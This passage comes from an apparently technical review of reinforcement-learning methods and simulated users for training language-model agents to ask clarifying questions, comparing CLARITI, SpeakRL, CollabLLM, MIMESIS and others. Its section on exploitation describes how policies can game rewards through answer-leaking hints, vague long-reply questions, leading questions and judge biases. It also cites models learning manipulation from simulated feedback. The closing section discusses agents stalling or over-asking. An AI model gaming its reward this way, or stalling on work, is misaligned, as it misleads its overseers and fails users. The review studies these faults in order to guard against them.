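The weights come from a separate experiment. GPT-5 removed one to three categories from complete issues, and an agent attempted 700 of the shortened versions. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the complete issues. The researchers then fitted a model to predict success from the remaining categories and calculated each category's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that category is added to different combinations of the others. The weights appear to be these values rescaled to add up to 1.

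Error information came out well ahead, but the confidence intervals overlap, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as a trend. They also argue that the most frequently missing information isn't the most important, but the paper is inconsistent about which information is missing most often. Its table lists error information as missing from 65% of issues and expected behavior from 33%, while the text gives the reverse. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most important, and the argument fails.

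A question is answerable if the full issue has the answer and the shortened one doesn't. If the shortened issue already has the answer, the question is redundant. Among questions written by GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, answerable ones more often asked for something the user could see or do, such as sharing a stack trace or running a test, while unanswerable ones asked about things like the internal order in which parts of a program run.

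The reward for a set of questions is

*r* = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance).

The first three terms are the share of questions that are not redundant, the share that are neither generic nor repetitive, and the share that are answerable. Relevance is the average weight of the categories the questions cover. A judge model assigns the scores in this order, and a set of questions that falls below the threshold at any stage gets a reward of zero. This keeps the model from getting credit for answerability by asking for facts it already has.

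Suppose CLARITI asks for the error message, the steps to reproduce it and the software version, and the user can answer only the first two questions. The relevance score is (0.340 + 0.143 + 0.163)/3 ≈ 0.22, and the reward is ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.22) ≈ 0.72. If it asked only for the error message, the reward would be about 0.84. Because every term is an average, filling a second gap earns no extra reward. Even so, reinforcement learning raised the number of questions from 1.5 to 3.0.

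The final test used 250 shortened issues from repositories that were not in the training data.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 |
| CLARITI trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 |
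| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 |
| No questions, full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI solved 36.80% of the issues, which is level with GPT-5 because they differed by only three issues. Its clearer advantage was asking about 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that it reached 88% of the performance possible with the full issues, but that figure includes issues the agent could solve without asking. Shortening the issues lowered the solve rate by 19.2 points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%.

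Most of CLARITI's questions got no useful answer. Its answerability of 0.373 works out to about 1.1 useful replies per issue, compared with 1.9 for GPT-5. CLARITI may have done as well as GPT-5 with fewer useful replies because it asked about more important things. For example, 26.4% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

The ablations only partly support this explanation. Without the relevance score, CLARITI solved 12 fewer issues, which could be partly chance. Without the answerability score, it solved 31 fewer, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context. But measured answerability fell only from 0.373 to 0.341, about the same as GPT-5 Nano's, and the agent solved 13 more issues with Nano's questions than with this version's. GPT-5 also asked more unhelpful questions per issue than any version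 of CLARITI without the same harm, so removing the answerability score must have changed something else as well.

An agent that asks everything at the start also can't ask questions that come up during the work. CLARITI could ask how to reproduce the time-series error, but it couldn't try to reproduce the error first, as PPP's agent did. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that CLARITI struggles to spot missing details when that requires a deep understanding of the code.

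### SpeakRL: a judge's opinion of the question

SpeakRL also leaves task success out of the reward. Its agent handles requests about restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and tourist attractions. The training data is about 25,000 conversations that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote by adding ambiguities to MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues. The researchers kept only conversations in which the agent asked for clarification and completed the task.

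During training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reads a conversation up to a point where the user's request is unclear. It earns up to 1 point for putting its private reasoning and its question inside the correct markers, and another point if a judge finds the question relevant, clear, specific and useful.

The judge gives zero to any turn without a question, so this score can never reward going ahead without asking. Acikgoz and colleagues say that SpeakRL learns both when to ask and what to ask, but the reward mainly teaches what to ask. The model has to learn when to ask from the choice of training examples. They acknowledge that not penalizing unnecessary questions could encourage excessive asking in other settings.

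| Agent | Task success | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.3 |

SpeakRL's conversations became shorter as its success rate rose, so it can't have succeeded in this test just by asking more questions. But DPO, which doesn't use the judge's score, came within 0.4 points of SpeakRL. That difference is much smaller than the variation between DPO's own runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. DPO's training pairs contrast a conversation in which the agent asks and succeeds with one in which it doesn't ask and fails. The gain over prompting therefore seems to come mostly from showing the model that asking leads to success.

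The results may also be specific to this setup. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the training conversations and simulated the user in the tests, so the agent may have learned to handle one model's way of phrasing requests. Acikgoz and colleagues also took their training and test material from the same part of MultiWOZ, which they warn could limit how well the results generalize.

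## Do gains made with simulated users carry over to real ones?

SpeakRL's agent may have learned to handle only one model's way of phrasing requests, and the same doubt applies to most of the results so far. A language model, often the same one, plays the user both in training, when the policy learns when to ask, and in evaluation. A real user might ignore the question, answer half of it or close the window.

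### How role-played users differ from people

Models trained as assistants tend to stay helpful and articulate when they play users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how far this takes them from real users' behavior in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with three conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, so any consistent difference comes from the user.

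In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when it asked which order to return, they wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and gave its confirmation, the order number and the refund method in one message. The return took eight turns with the person and three with GPT-4o.

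Role-played users are cooperative, which makes questions look more valuable than they are. In the jacket example, suppose the user's reply settles which jacket is meant with probability *a*, and otherwise the model guesses as before. Asking then beats guessing when *p* < 1 − 0.05/*a*. If a simulated user always answers, the break-even point is 0.95. If real users gave a usable answer only half the time, it would be 0.90, and a model that had learned the 0.95 threshold would ask when *p* was between the two, even though the question wasn't worth the penalty. It would also have had no practice continuing after a reply like "I am not sure".

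Simulated users also state more of their request up front. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5 mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, while people put 32% of theirs there. If the opening message already includes the order number, for example, the agent never has to ask for it. Simulated users can therefore make training requests clearer than the dataset's designer intended.

Users' patience is harder to measure. Zhou and colleagues say simulated users lack realistic frustration, and they quote a person who wrote "This is ridiculous". But on the same 50 tasks, words expressing emotion appeared in 1.3% of turns for both people and GPT-5 mini. The word counts also don't show whether a complaint followed a mistake by the agent. If simulated users are more patient, the model will learn that a fifth question does no more harm than the first, unless the reward penalizes extra questions.

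People also vary more than simulated users. They wrote messages of three words or fewer in 29.0% of turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. A model trained with one predictable user can learn to ask the kind of question that suits that user and to skip questions whose answers rarely change, as with the vegetarian diners earlier.

Explicit and predictable simulated users give a model less practice in asking, while cooperative and patient ones make asking look better than it is. Because these effects oppose each other, nobody can predict from these traits alone whether a model will ask real users too much or too little.

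The comparison may understate the difference. The 451 participants were also paid to play a part, and had no flight or air purifier of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the person had followed the instructions with reasonable effort, which could have removed some of the least cooperative people.

### Scoring a simulated user's faithfulness

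Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index out of 100. Four compare how simulated and human customers write, share information, express doubt or ask for clarification, and react when something goes wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates on easier and harder tasks, and the sixth compares ratings of the agent. For each behavior, if *M* is the simulated users' rate and *H* is the human rate, the match is

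100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, so its match for politeness is 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48.

| Who plays the customer | Writing style | Sharing information | Doubt and clarification | Reaction to problems | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
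| GPT-4o mini | 40.6 | 84.7 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 72.1 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models weren't reliably better. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. GPT-4o mini, which simulates the user in CollabLLM, did fairly well overall, but its writing is very unlike a customer's.

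UserLM-8B scored surprisingly low for a model trained to simulate users. Its messages contained nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes as people's messages did, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user. Zhou and colleagues think small specialized models have trouble following long instructions, which τ-bench requires.

The index's "doubt and clarification" score counts the customer's own hedges and questions. The index doesn't measure whether a simulated customer answers the agent's clarifying questions the way a person would, which matters when training a model to ask.

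Telling the simulated user to behave more like a person didn't help much. In a small trial, GPT-5 mini was prompted to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people, but uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Success rates and ratings

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, as high as 77.8%, and lower with the four specialized models. Simulated customers can therefore inflate an agent's score by 14 points even if the agent was never trained on them.

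Simulated users also give more favorable feedback than real ones. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as the human customers, its average rating was 1.11 points higher for how human the agent seemed (on a three-point scale) and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again (on a five-point scale). However, it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Such differences between model and human ratings could make rewards like CollabLLM's interactivity score unreliable, because they depend on a model's impression of a conversation.

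τ-bench's automatic check of the database doesn't match people's opinions well either. People judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check scored as failures, and judged it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Some of this must be the people's mistake, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record, and τ-bench has known errors in its tasks. But MUA-RL trains on a check of this kind, so its agent could improve on the benchmark without customers noticing.

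### Changing only the simulated user

None of this shows that an unrealistic simulated user trains a worse assistant, since a simulator can be useful for training without being realistic in every respect. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a simulated user by the assistant it helps to train.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO, changing only the simulated user and keeping the algorithm, judges and scoring instructions the same. At the start of each conversation, the simulated user received a summary, which the assistant didn't see, of what a real person had wanted. The summaries were taken from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models. After at most five user messages, two judge models read the summary and scored the whole conversation.

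Qwen2.5 14B played all the main simulated users. In the simplest version, the model was prompted to role-play a person with the given aim. A second version took its opening message from a real user and role-played the rest. A third added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. For the trained simulated user, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write the human side of WildChat conversations.

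The first test of the assistants used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for judging the reply. A different group of judge models scored the replies. The win rate is against the untrained assistant.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-played, 14B | 55.4% | 53.6% |
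| Role-played with a real opening message, 14B | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-played with a persona, 14B | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-played with a persona, newer 32B model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |

Personas helped here, although the realistic prompt in Zhou and colleagues' trial lowered the index. But personas didn't close the gap, and training with the smallest fine-tuned simulated user produced a slightly better assistant than training with the largest role-played one.

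Suh and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that making a role-played user larger brings no gain. When they compared two Qwen3 models as role-played users, the assistant trained with the 32B version beat the one trained with the 14B version in 53.3% of cases, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Size helped more with fine-tuned users, where the 32B version's assistant beat the 14B version's in 56.8% of cases.

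The fine-tuned user's advantage over the plainest role-played one was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it satisfied 12.9 points more of the checklist. The difference wasn't significant in math or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mainly on whether the model can solve the problem. So the result may not carry over to the software and customer-service agents described earlier.

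This fine-tuned simulated user was modeled on UserLM-8B, which ranked near the bottom of the faithfulness index, and both were trained on WildChat. This training method seems to suit open-ended chat, where a user needs only a general aim, better than τ-bench, where the user has to keep track of names, order numbers and rules.

### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

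| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with a fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with a fine-tuned user, against trained with a role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The assistant trained with a role-played user was no more popular than the one without that training. Participants often called the other trained assistant more personal and natural, though some found its responses too long.

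The role-played user in this study was the simplest one and had also done worst on WildBench. Participants never saw the assistant trained with personas, so the 50.6% result may not apply to every role-played user. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant per simulated user, so the intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs. The consistent pattern across seven simulated users on WildBench makes chance a less likely explanation.

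Testing each assistant with simulated users it didn't train with is a cheaper check. The next table gives the judges' average scores out of 100. The last column is for a second fine-tuned user, trained on later conversations.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with plain role-play | Persona | Fine-tuned | Second fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 68.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-play | 88.5 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
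| Persona | 87.6 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

When tested with a plain role-played user, all three trained assistants look about equally good. Most published tests use this kind of user, and relying on one here would have hidden the difference that people noticed. With the fine-tuned users, the assistant trained on plain role-play falls well behind. In a comparison with the assistant trained on role-play after real opening messages, the gap also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned user got longer.

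Suh and colleagues suggest using such cross-tests as a substitute for studies with people. The ranking agreed with the human one. But with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, while people saw no difference between the two. The judges in the cross-tests had also supplied the training reward, so part of that gain may come from training the assistant to suit those judges. A higher score with unfamiliar simulated users isn't enough to predict that people will prefer the assistant.

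### Training with users who refuse to clarify

*MIMESIS*, from Meta, combines a more realistic simulated user with agent training. The simulated user was first trained on 21.2 million examples of what people wrote next in a conversation, then on 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies.

GPT-5.6 searched those conversations for difficult behavior, and the researchers used its notes to define 13 kinds. Five bear directly on asking:

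- judging the answer by a standard the user never stated
- refusing to answer a clarifying question, or answering only part of it
- leaving out information and then blaming the assistant for not guessing it
- contradicting an earlier statement
- presenting something false as an established fact.

In four others, the user changes the task partway through: tightening the requirements, adding restrictions that rule out the proposed solution, switching to another goal, or dropping the conversation. In the last four, the user persists with an impossible request, packs too many demands into one message, complains without saying what is wrong, or belittles the assistant.

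Asking a question is less useful when one of these users refuses to clarify but more useful when one has unstated standards, so training with them doesn't simply teach a model to ask less. GPT-5.6 found 285 cases of unstated standards and 78 of refused or partial clarification. The count of 78 doesn't show how likely a real user is to refuse, because the count also depends on how many clarifying questions the assistants asked.

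The simulated user practiced the behaviors in customer-support scenarios. A judge scored whether it displayed the assigned behavior (*e*), did so at a suitable point (*p*), sounded natural (*n*) and stayed consistent with the facts (*c*), and the reward was

(2*e* + 1.5*p* + *n* + 0.5*c*) / 5.

The program halved the reward if the simulated user described the difficult behavior instead of acting it out. At first, the larger model did this in 41% of its attempts, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". A third of the training scenarios called for no difficult behavior, so that the model would also learn to play an ordinary customer.

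*MIMESIS* reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users but on 82.4% to 84.4% with three frontier models as users. This 19-to-21-point difference suggests a larger exaggeration than Zhou and colleagues found, but the real-user figure may come from their data, which they collected with a GPT-5.2 agent. Their success rate with people was also 63.6%, and their human scores for each behavior match those in *MIMESIS*. If the figure is theirs, some of the difference is probably due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

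The same problem affects the claim that the new simulated user is realistically difficult. The simulated user comes closer than the frontier models to reproducing the 63.6% success rate. But if GPT-5.5 would have done better with real customers, a simulated user that keeps its success rate at 63.6% is harder to deal with than a person.

The transfer tests used eight of UserRL's tasks, three of which were new to the agents. The researchers trained one Qwen3 8B agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with the new simulated user, then tested both with nine other simulated users. The second agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.54 to the first agent's 26.10. The average rose to 31.09 when a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then wrote advice to guide the agent's training.

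One of the three new tasks is UserRL's task of clarifying vague requests. The untrained agent scored 183.75 when tested with a simulated user called Ditto-8B. Training with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user lowered the score to 174.50, while training with the new simulated user raised it to 206.25. This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of simulated user affects how well a model asks. However, UserRL's version of the task is small, and no person took part in any of the transfer tests. The assistant trained on plain role-play also did better with unfamiliar simulated users, but people didn't prefer it.

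### Why did CollabLLM do better with people?

CollabLLM also trained with a role-played user, and its 201 human participants rated the trained model somewhat higher than the untrained one. Suh and colleagues based their study on CollabLLM and used the same three kinds of writing, so the task is unlikely to explain their different result, but the studies differed in several other ways.

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
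|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| Role-played user | GPT-4o mini, with a finished article and instructions to be vague and make mistakes | Qwen2.5 14B, with a summary of the user's aim |
| Reward | Task success, length and judged interactivity, for each reply | Judged quality of the whole conversation |
| What people did | Used one assistant, then rated the document and the conversation | Chose between two replies at every turn |

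The last row may matter most. Suppose one assistant asks what the personal statement is for, and the other writes a draft. If the participant picks the draft, they never find out what the question would have led to. If they pick the question and answer it, both assistants continue from that same conversation, so the next draft from the assistant that didn't ask may improve just as much. WildBench has a similar limitation, since it scores a single reply and the assistant's questions are never answered. CollabLLM's participants stayed with one assistant to the end, so their ratings could reflect what its questions had led to.

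This can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulated user did win under the side-by-side method. That difference comes from the simulated user or from luck in training, regardless of what the method missed about questions.

The rewards also encouraged different behavior. CollabLLM's reward favored questions, and its human study suited an assistant that asks them. The model also first learned from GPT-4o's replies, so some of what people liked may have come from imitating GPT-4o rather than from practice with a simulated user.

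The baselines were similar, since both studies included an untrained assistant. The two studies may not conflict, because CollabLLM's lead in average ratings was small and the interval around the 50.6% win rate includes a small real preference. A fairer comparison would have people hold separate conversations with two assistants trained by CollabLLM's method, one trained with a role-played user and the other with a fine-tuned user.

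### Which studies measured asking?

Someone can prefer an assistant for its prose without caring whether it asks good questions. Few of the studies separate the two.

| Study | People | Evidence about asking |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | 201 | Comments on the assistant's questions, alongside ratings of the whole conversation |
| PPP | 33 | How often the agent asked, how much effort its questions took, and whether there were too many |
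| Zhou and colleagues | 451 | Survey questions on the number of clarifying questions and the effort of answering them |
| Suh and colleagues | 283 | None in the main results, which count preferred replies |
| *MIMESIS* | None in the transfer tests | One task about clarifying vague requests, with simulated users |

Zhou and colleagues surveyed people about an agent that the researchers hadn't trained, so the survey can't show whether training with simulated users improves asking. PPP comes closest to a direct test. Its agent learned from a role-played user, and its willingness to ask carried over to people better than its skill at asking questions that were easy to answer.

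## How can a model exploit the simulated user or the judge?

A simulated user can make mistakes that don't benefit the model in training. In a hand check for *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the clarifying question was "Which expense?" The hidden intent was selling, general and administrative expenses, but the 3-billion-parameter simulated user answered with research and development. A reply like that makes a good question look useless, and the policy trained with this user learned to ask less often.

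Exploitation occurs when the policy scores higher because of a mistake by the simulated user or the judge. Training then makes whatever triggers the mistake more common. This doesn't require any intent, since training reinforces anything that raises the score.

In the cross-tests by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with a plain role-played user led the untrained one by 20 points with that user, but by only 12 with the fine-tuned user. The lead could have shrunk because the assistant had learned to exploit its training user or because it was unprepared for a harder one. These explanations are hard to tell apart from scores alone.

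Suh and colleagues cite Williams and colleagues (2024), who found that models optimized for simulated users' feedback can learn targeted manipulation and deception. That work wasn't about clarifying questions, but a model trained to ask them could exploit its training in at least four ways.

### Users who give away the answer

In the AmbigQA tests by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user sees the answer it is supposed to want and has to guide the model toward it. Its prompt asks for a short reply that doesn't contain the answer, or "None" if no reply would fit. A program then searches each reply for the answer. If the reply contains it, the program discards the reply and counts the exchange as a failure, as it does for "None".

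This filter catches only the answer itself. In one test, the user asked who won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, and the model repeated the question by asking which individual or organization had won. The user replied, "The individuals who won", and the plural showed that there was more than one winner. The direct-answer model had named only Kailash Satyarthi, but after this reply the model named both Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai.

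A policy could take this further by listing four guesses and asking which one the user means. If the user replied "the third", that would reveal the answer without containing a word of it. The *Sea of Monsters* question described earlier came close to this by offering the user a choice of two release years.

The filter can also discard harmless replies. For an AmbigQA question about who has the most Instagram followers, one annotated answer is Instagram's own account, so a user who replied "the top account on Instagram" would fail the check.

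These hints appeared in tests, but no experiment shows that training taught the model to look for them. It could have, because Zhang and colleagues describe the filter only for the tests. In training, a smaller fine-tuned model played the user. It had learned from about 18,000 replies that GPT-4 wrote while seeing the answers, and the model that gave the final answers had learned from the same replies. One model could therefore have learned to give hints and the other to use them.

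It is safer to give the simulated user the intended question instead of the answer. CIGAsk's prompts do this, so the user knows that the question is about 2019 but not that the answer is 73,260. Zhang and colleagues couldn't do this for most of their training questions, which came with annotated answers but no rewritten version of the question.

### Broad questions that draw long replies

InfoPO rewards a question when the user's reply changes what the agent does next. "Could you tell me more?" might draw a long reply that greatly changes the agent's next action, whether or not it helps with the task. To check for this, Kong and colleagues compared targeted questions, which ask for at least one specific item the task needs, such as an order number, with generic questions, which are broad openers that name no such item.

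They made the comparison with and without InfoPO's gate, which gives information gain less weight when attempts at the same task differ in success.

| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by information gain | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
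| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Length-matched gap | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The length-matched gap is the average difference in reward between targeted and generic questions, paired so that their responses have similar length. With the gate, targeted questions scored 0.319 higher, about twice the unmatched difference of 0.156, so longer responses don't explain their advantage. Without the gate, generic questions scored slightly higher.

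Removing the gate also made responses about a third longer and lowered the average benchmark score from 0.455 to 0.400 for the 7B model and from 0.481 to 0.425 for the 4B model. This looks a good deal like exploitation, because without the gate vague questions earned as much reward as specific ones.

Kong and colleagues don't report how common each kind of question was among all turns, so the shares in the top 10% don't show how often the policy asked generic questions. Some generic questions are also sensible. "How can I help you today?" earns a high reward because the user's reply contains the whole request. It also isn't clear whether "response length" refers to the user's replies, which are the concern here, or to the agent's messages, as it does elsewhere in the paper.

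In another check, on τ²-Bench, actions labeled good earned an average reward of 0.380 and meaningless ones 0.017. But any message that wasn't empty or repeated counted as good, so a vague question usually would too. The check shows only that the reward doesn't favor broken or repeated actions.

Deng and colleagues' clarifier is a more direct case, because it learned in training to repeatedly ask "anything to add?"

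### Questions that aren't questions

Some CIGAsk policies wrote a question and then made up the user's reply. Others restated the request instead of asking anything. In both cases the simulated user had nothing to respond to. These were the most common faults in the clarification turns, and they appeared during reinforcement learning, since the model had never asked for clarification before then.

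The policy doesn't seem to have gained reward by making up user replies. CIGAsk's information gain compares the correct answer's probability with and without the real user's reply. A made-up reply is part of the model's own message, so it appears in both cases and adds nothing to the difference. CIGAsk also applies a penalty of 0.3 for malformed questions.

The bonus for asking may create a loophole. On an ambiguous query, asking earns 0.3 and not asking loses 0.3. If a malformed question still counts as asking, the bonus and the penalty cancel, and the policy does better with a fake question than with none. But when the researchers removed the bonus, the failure rate among clarification turns roughly doubled. If the policy had been writing fake questions to collect the bonus, the rate should have fallen, so the malformed questions look more like a lack of skill.

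A well-formed but misleading question could exploit the same formula. Suppose the user is equally likely to mean 2018 or 2019. After "Which year?", the right figure has a probability of 0.2, and the user's reply raises it to 0.8. "You mean 2018, right?" raises the 2018 figure to 0.5 and lowers the 2019 figure to 0.05 before the user replies. The reply again raises the right figure to 0.8.

| Question | Gain if the user means 2018 | Gain if the user means 2019 | Average | Average with CIGAsk's limit of 2 |
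|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which year?" | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| "You mean 2018, right?" | 0.47 | 2.77 | 1.62 | 1.24 |

Without a limit, the leading question would earn more on average, because the user can correct a mistake the question introduced. CIGAsk's limit removes this advantage in this example. Deng and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by starting from the prediction made before the question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* doesn't report any policy learning to ask leading questions.

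### Judges with stable biases

A judge's random errors mostly cancel out over many conversations, but a consistent preference pushes training in one direction. Suh and colleagues mention that language-model judges are known to prefer longer answers and their own writing. They treat overfitting to the judge as a risk to guard against, but don't measure how much occurred.

Some of their participants' comments fit such a bias. People liked the complete drafts and clean structure of the assistant trained with a plain role-played user, but often found its writing stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. Some found the responses of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user too long or too literary. The same two judges scored both assistants in training, and one of them, Qwen3 32B, belongs to the same model family as the assistants. However, the study didn't test whether the judges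 encouraged these habits.

If the judge rewards engagement, as CollabLLM's interactivity score does, the policy could earn more reward by asking clarifying questions that sound attentive but don't improve the result. CollabLLM's results don't show whether its model asked such questions.

Volcano Engine's developers traced repetitive text to a judge's coarse scoring. This may not have been exploitation either, because a judge that gives different replies the same score provides little guidance to the policy.

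### How good are the defenses?

Testing a policy with a different simulated user can expose its dependence on one user's quirks. Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO with GPT-4.1 in place of its usual user, GPT-4o mini. The average score rose from 0.552 to 0.558 on UserRL's tasks, from 0.480 to 0.502 on ColBench and from 0.173 to 0.215 on τ²-Bench. This is mildly reassuring, but a more capable user makes fewer mistakes, which could raise scores enough to hide the loss of an exploit. It would help to know how much an untrained agent gained from the same change.

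The new user also has to be independent of the one used in training. Zhang and colleagues used different simulated users for training and testing, partly to avoid overfitting. But the training user had learned from GPT-4's replies, and GPT-4 played the test user, so both may give the same kinds of hint. Suh and colleagues tested with a second fine-tuned user that was more independent, because it had learned from later conversations with other assistants.

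Limiting what the user reveals deals with broad questions more directly. CIGAsk's simulated user gives only the detail the model asked about, pushes back on vague questions, and has to answer in under 20 words, so a broad question gets the model almost no information. This makes the user somewhat less realistic, since many people would respond to "Could you tell me more?" by mentioning the year. A user who gives only one detail at a time also teaches the model to split up questions that a real person could easily answer together.

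Letting the simulated user refuse to answer has a similar effect. In the AmbigQA tests, a question that doesn't address the ambiguity gets the reply "None" and counts as a failure. Deng and colleagues' simulated user refuses to answer vague questions. The simulated users in *MIMESIS* sometimes refuse to answer even good questions, which discourages a policy from relying on cooperation but doesn't stop it from exploiting hints when the user does answer.

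Using several judges helps more in testing than in training. Suh and colleagues averaged two judges' scores for the training reward, and on WildBench they took a majority vote of three other judges. Suppose four replies are equally good, but two of them have headings. One training judge gives those two 8 and the others 6, while the second judge gives all four 6. The averages are 7, 7, 6 and 6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the replies with headings still get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as with the biased judge alone. Averaging weakens the bias only when the replies also differ in other ways. A majority vote can overrule one judge's bias, but it can't correct a preference for length that all three share.

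People can catch problems that none of these checks were designed to find, if they read enough conversations. In the hand check of CIGAsk's 7-billion-parameter simulated user, all eight replies were accurate, but with so few cases the true error rate could still be as high as about 31% (one-sided 95% limit). Someone would have to read about 59 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 5% of conversations. They should find it sooner if they read the highest-scoring conversations first, since an exploit raises the score.

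These checks also have to continue during training. Suh and colleagues warn that as the policy changes, it can lead the conversation into situations unlike anything in the simulated user's training data, where the user's replies become unrealistic and the policy can exploit them. They suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, which limits how much errors build up but may be too short for a clarifying question to improve the outcome. They also suggest collecting new conversations between people and the current policy and retraining the simulated user on them, but this brings back much of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

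## Does the training teach models to ask too much or to stall?

Asking too many questions, or continuing to ask instead of doing the work, can be signs in a trained model's conversations that it is exploiting its reward. Training can also leave a model asking too few questions.

### Three faults and how to count them

The spreadsheet task described earlier can illustrate all three faults. The user wants the agent to copy a sheet, center every value and color the header cells sky blue.

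| Fault | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Over-asking | The request gives the color, and the agent asks for it anyway | Questions on clear requests, repeated questions, and questions whose answers change nothing |
| Under-asking | The request leaves out the color, and the agent picks navy | Wrong results on vague requests after too few questions or none |
| Stalling | The request leaves out the color, and the agent asks about it, then asks whether it may begin, without copying the sheet or centering anything | Turns spent asking while the agent still has work it could do, and conversations that end with that work undone |

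A question can be worth asking even if the reply doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose an agent asks which color to use and the user names the one it would have picked anyway. Another user would have wanted a different color. A fair test of over-asking would therefore cover all the replies a user might plausibly give. LHAW's benign items come close to this, since agents reliably complete them without the missing detail.

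To measure under-asking, Khebour and Krishnaswamy count the ambiguous episodes in which the model answers wrongly without asking anything. They call the share of such episodes "hallucinated certainty". This measure misses a model that asks once when it needs to ask twice, so they also compare the number of questions with the number each episode requires.

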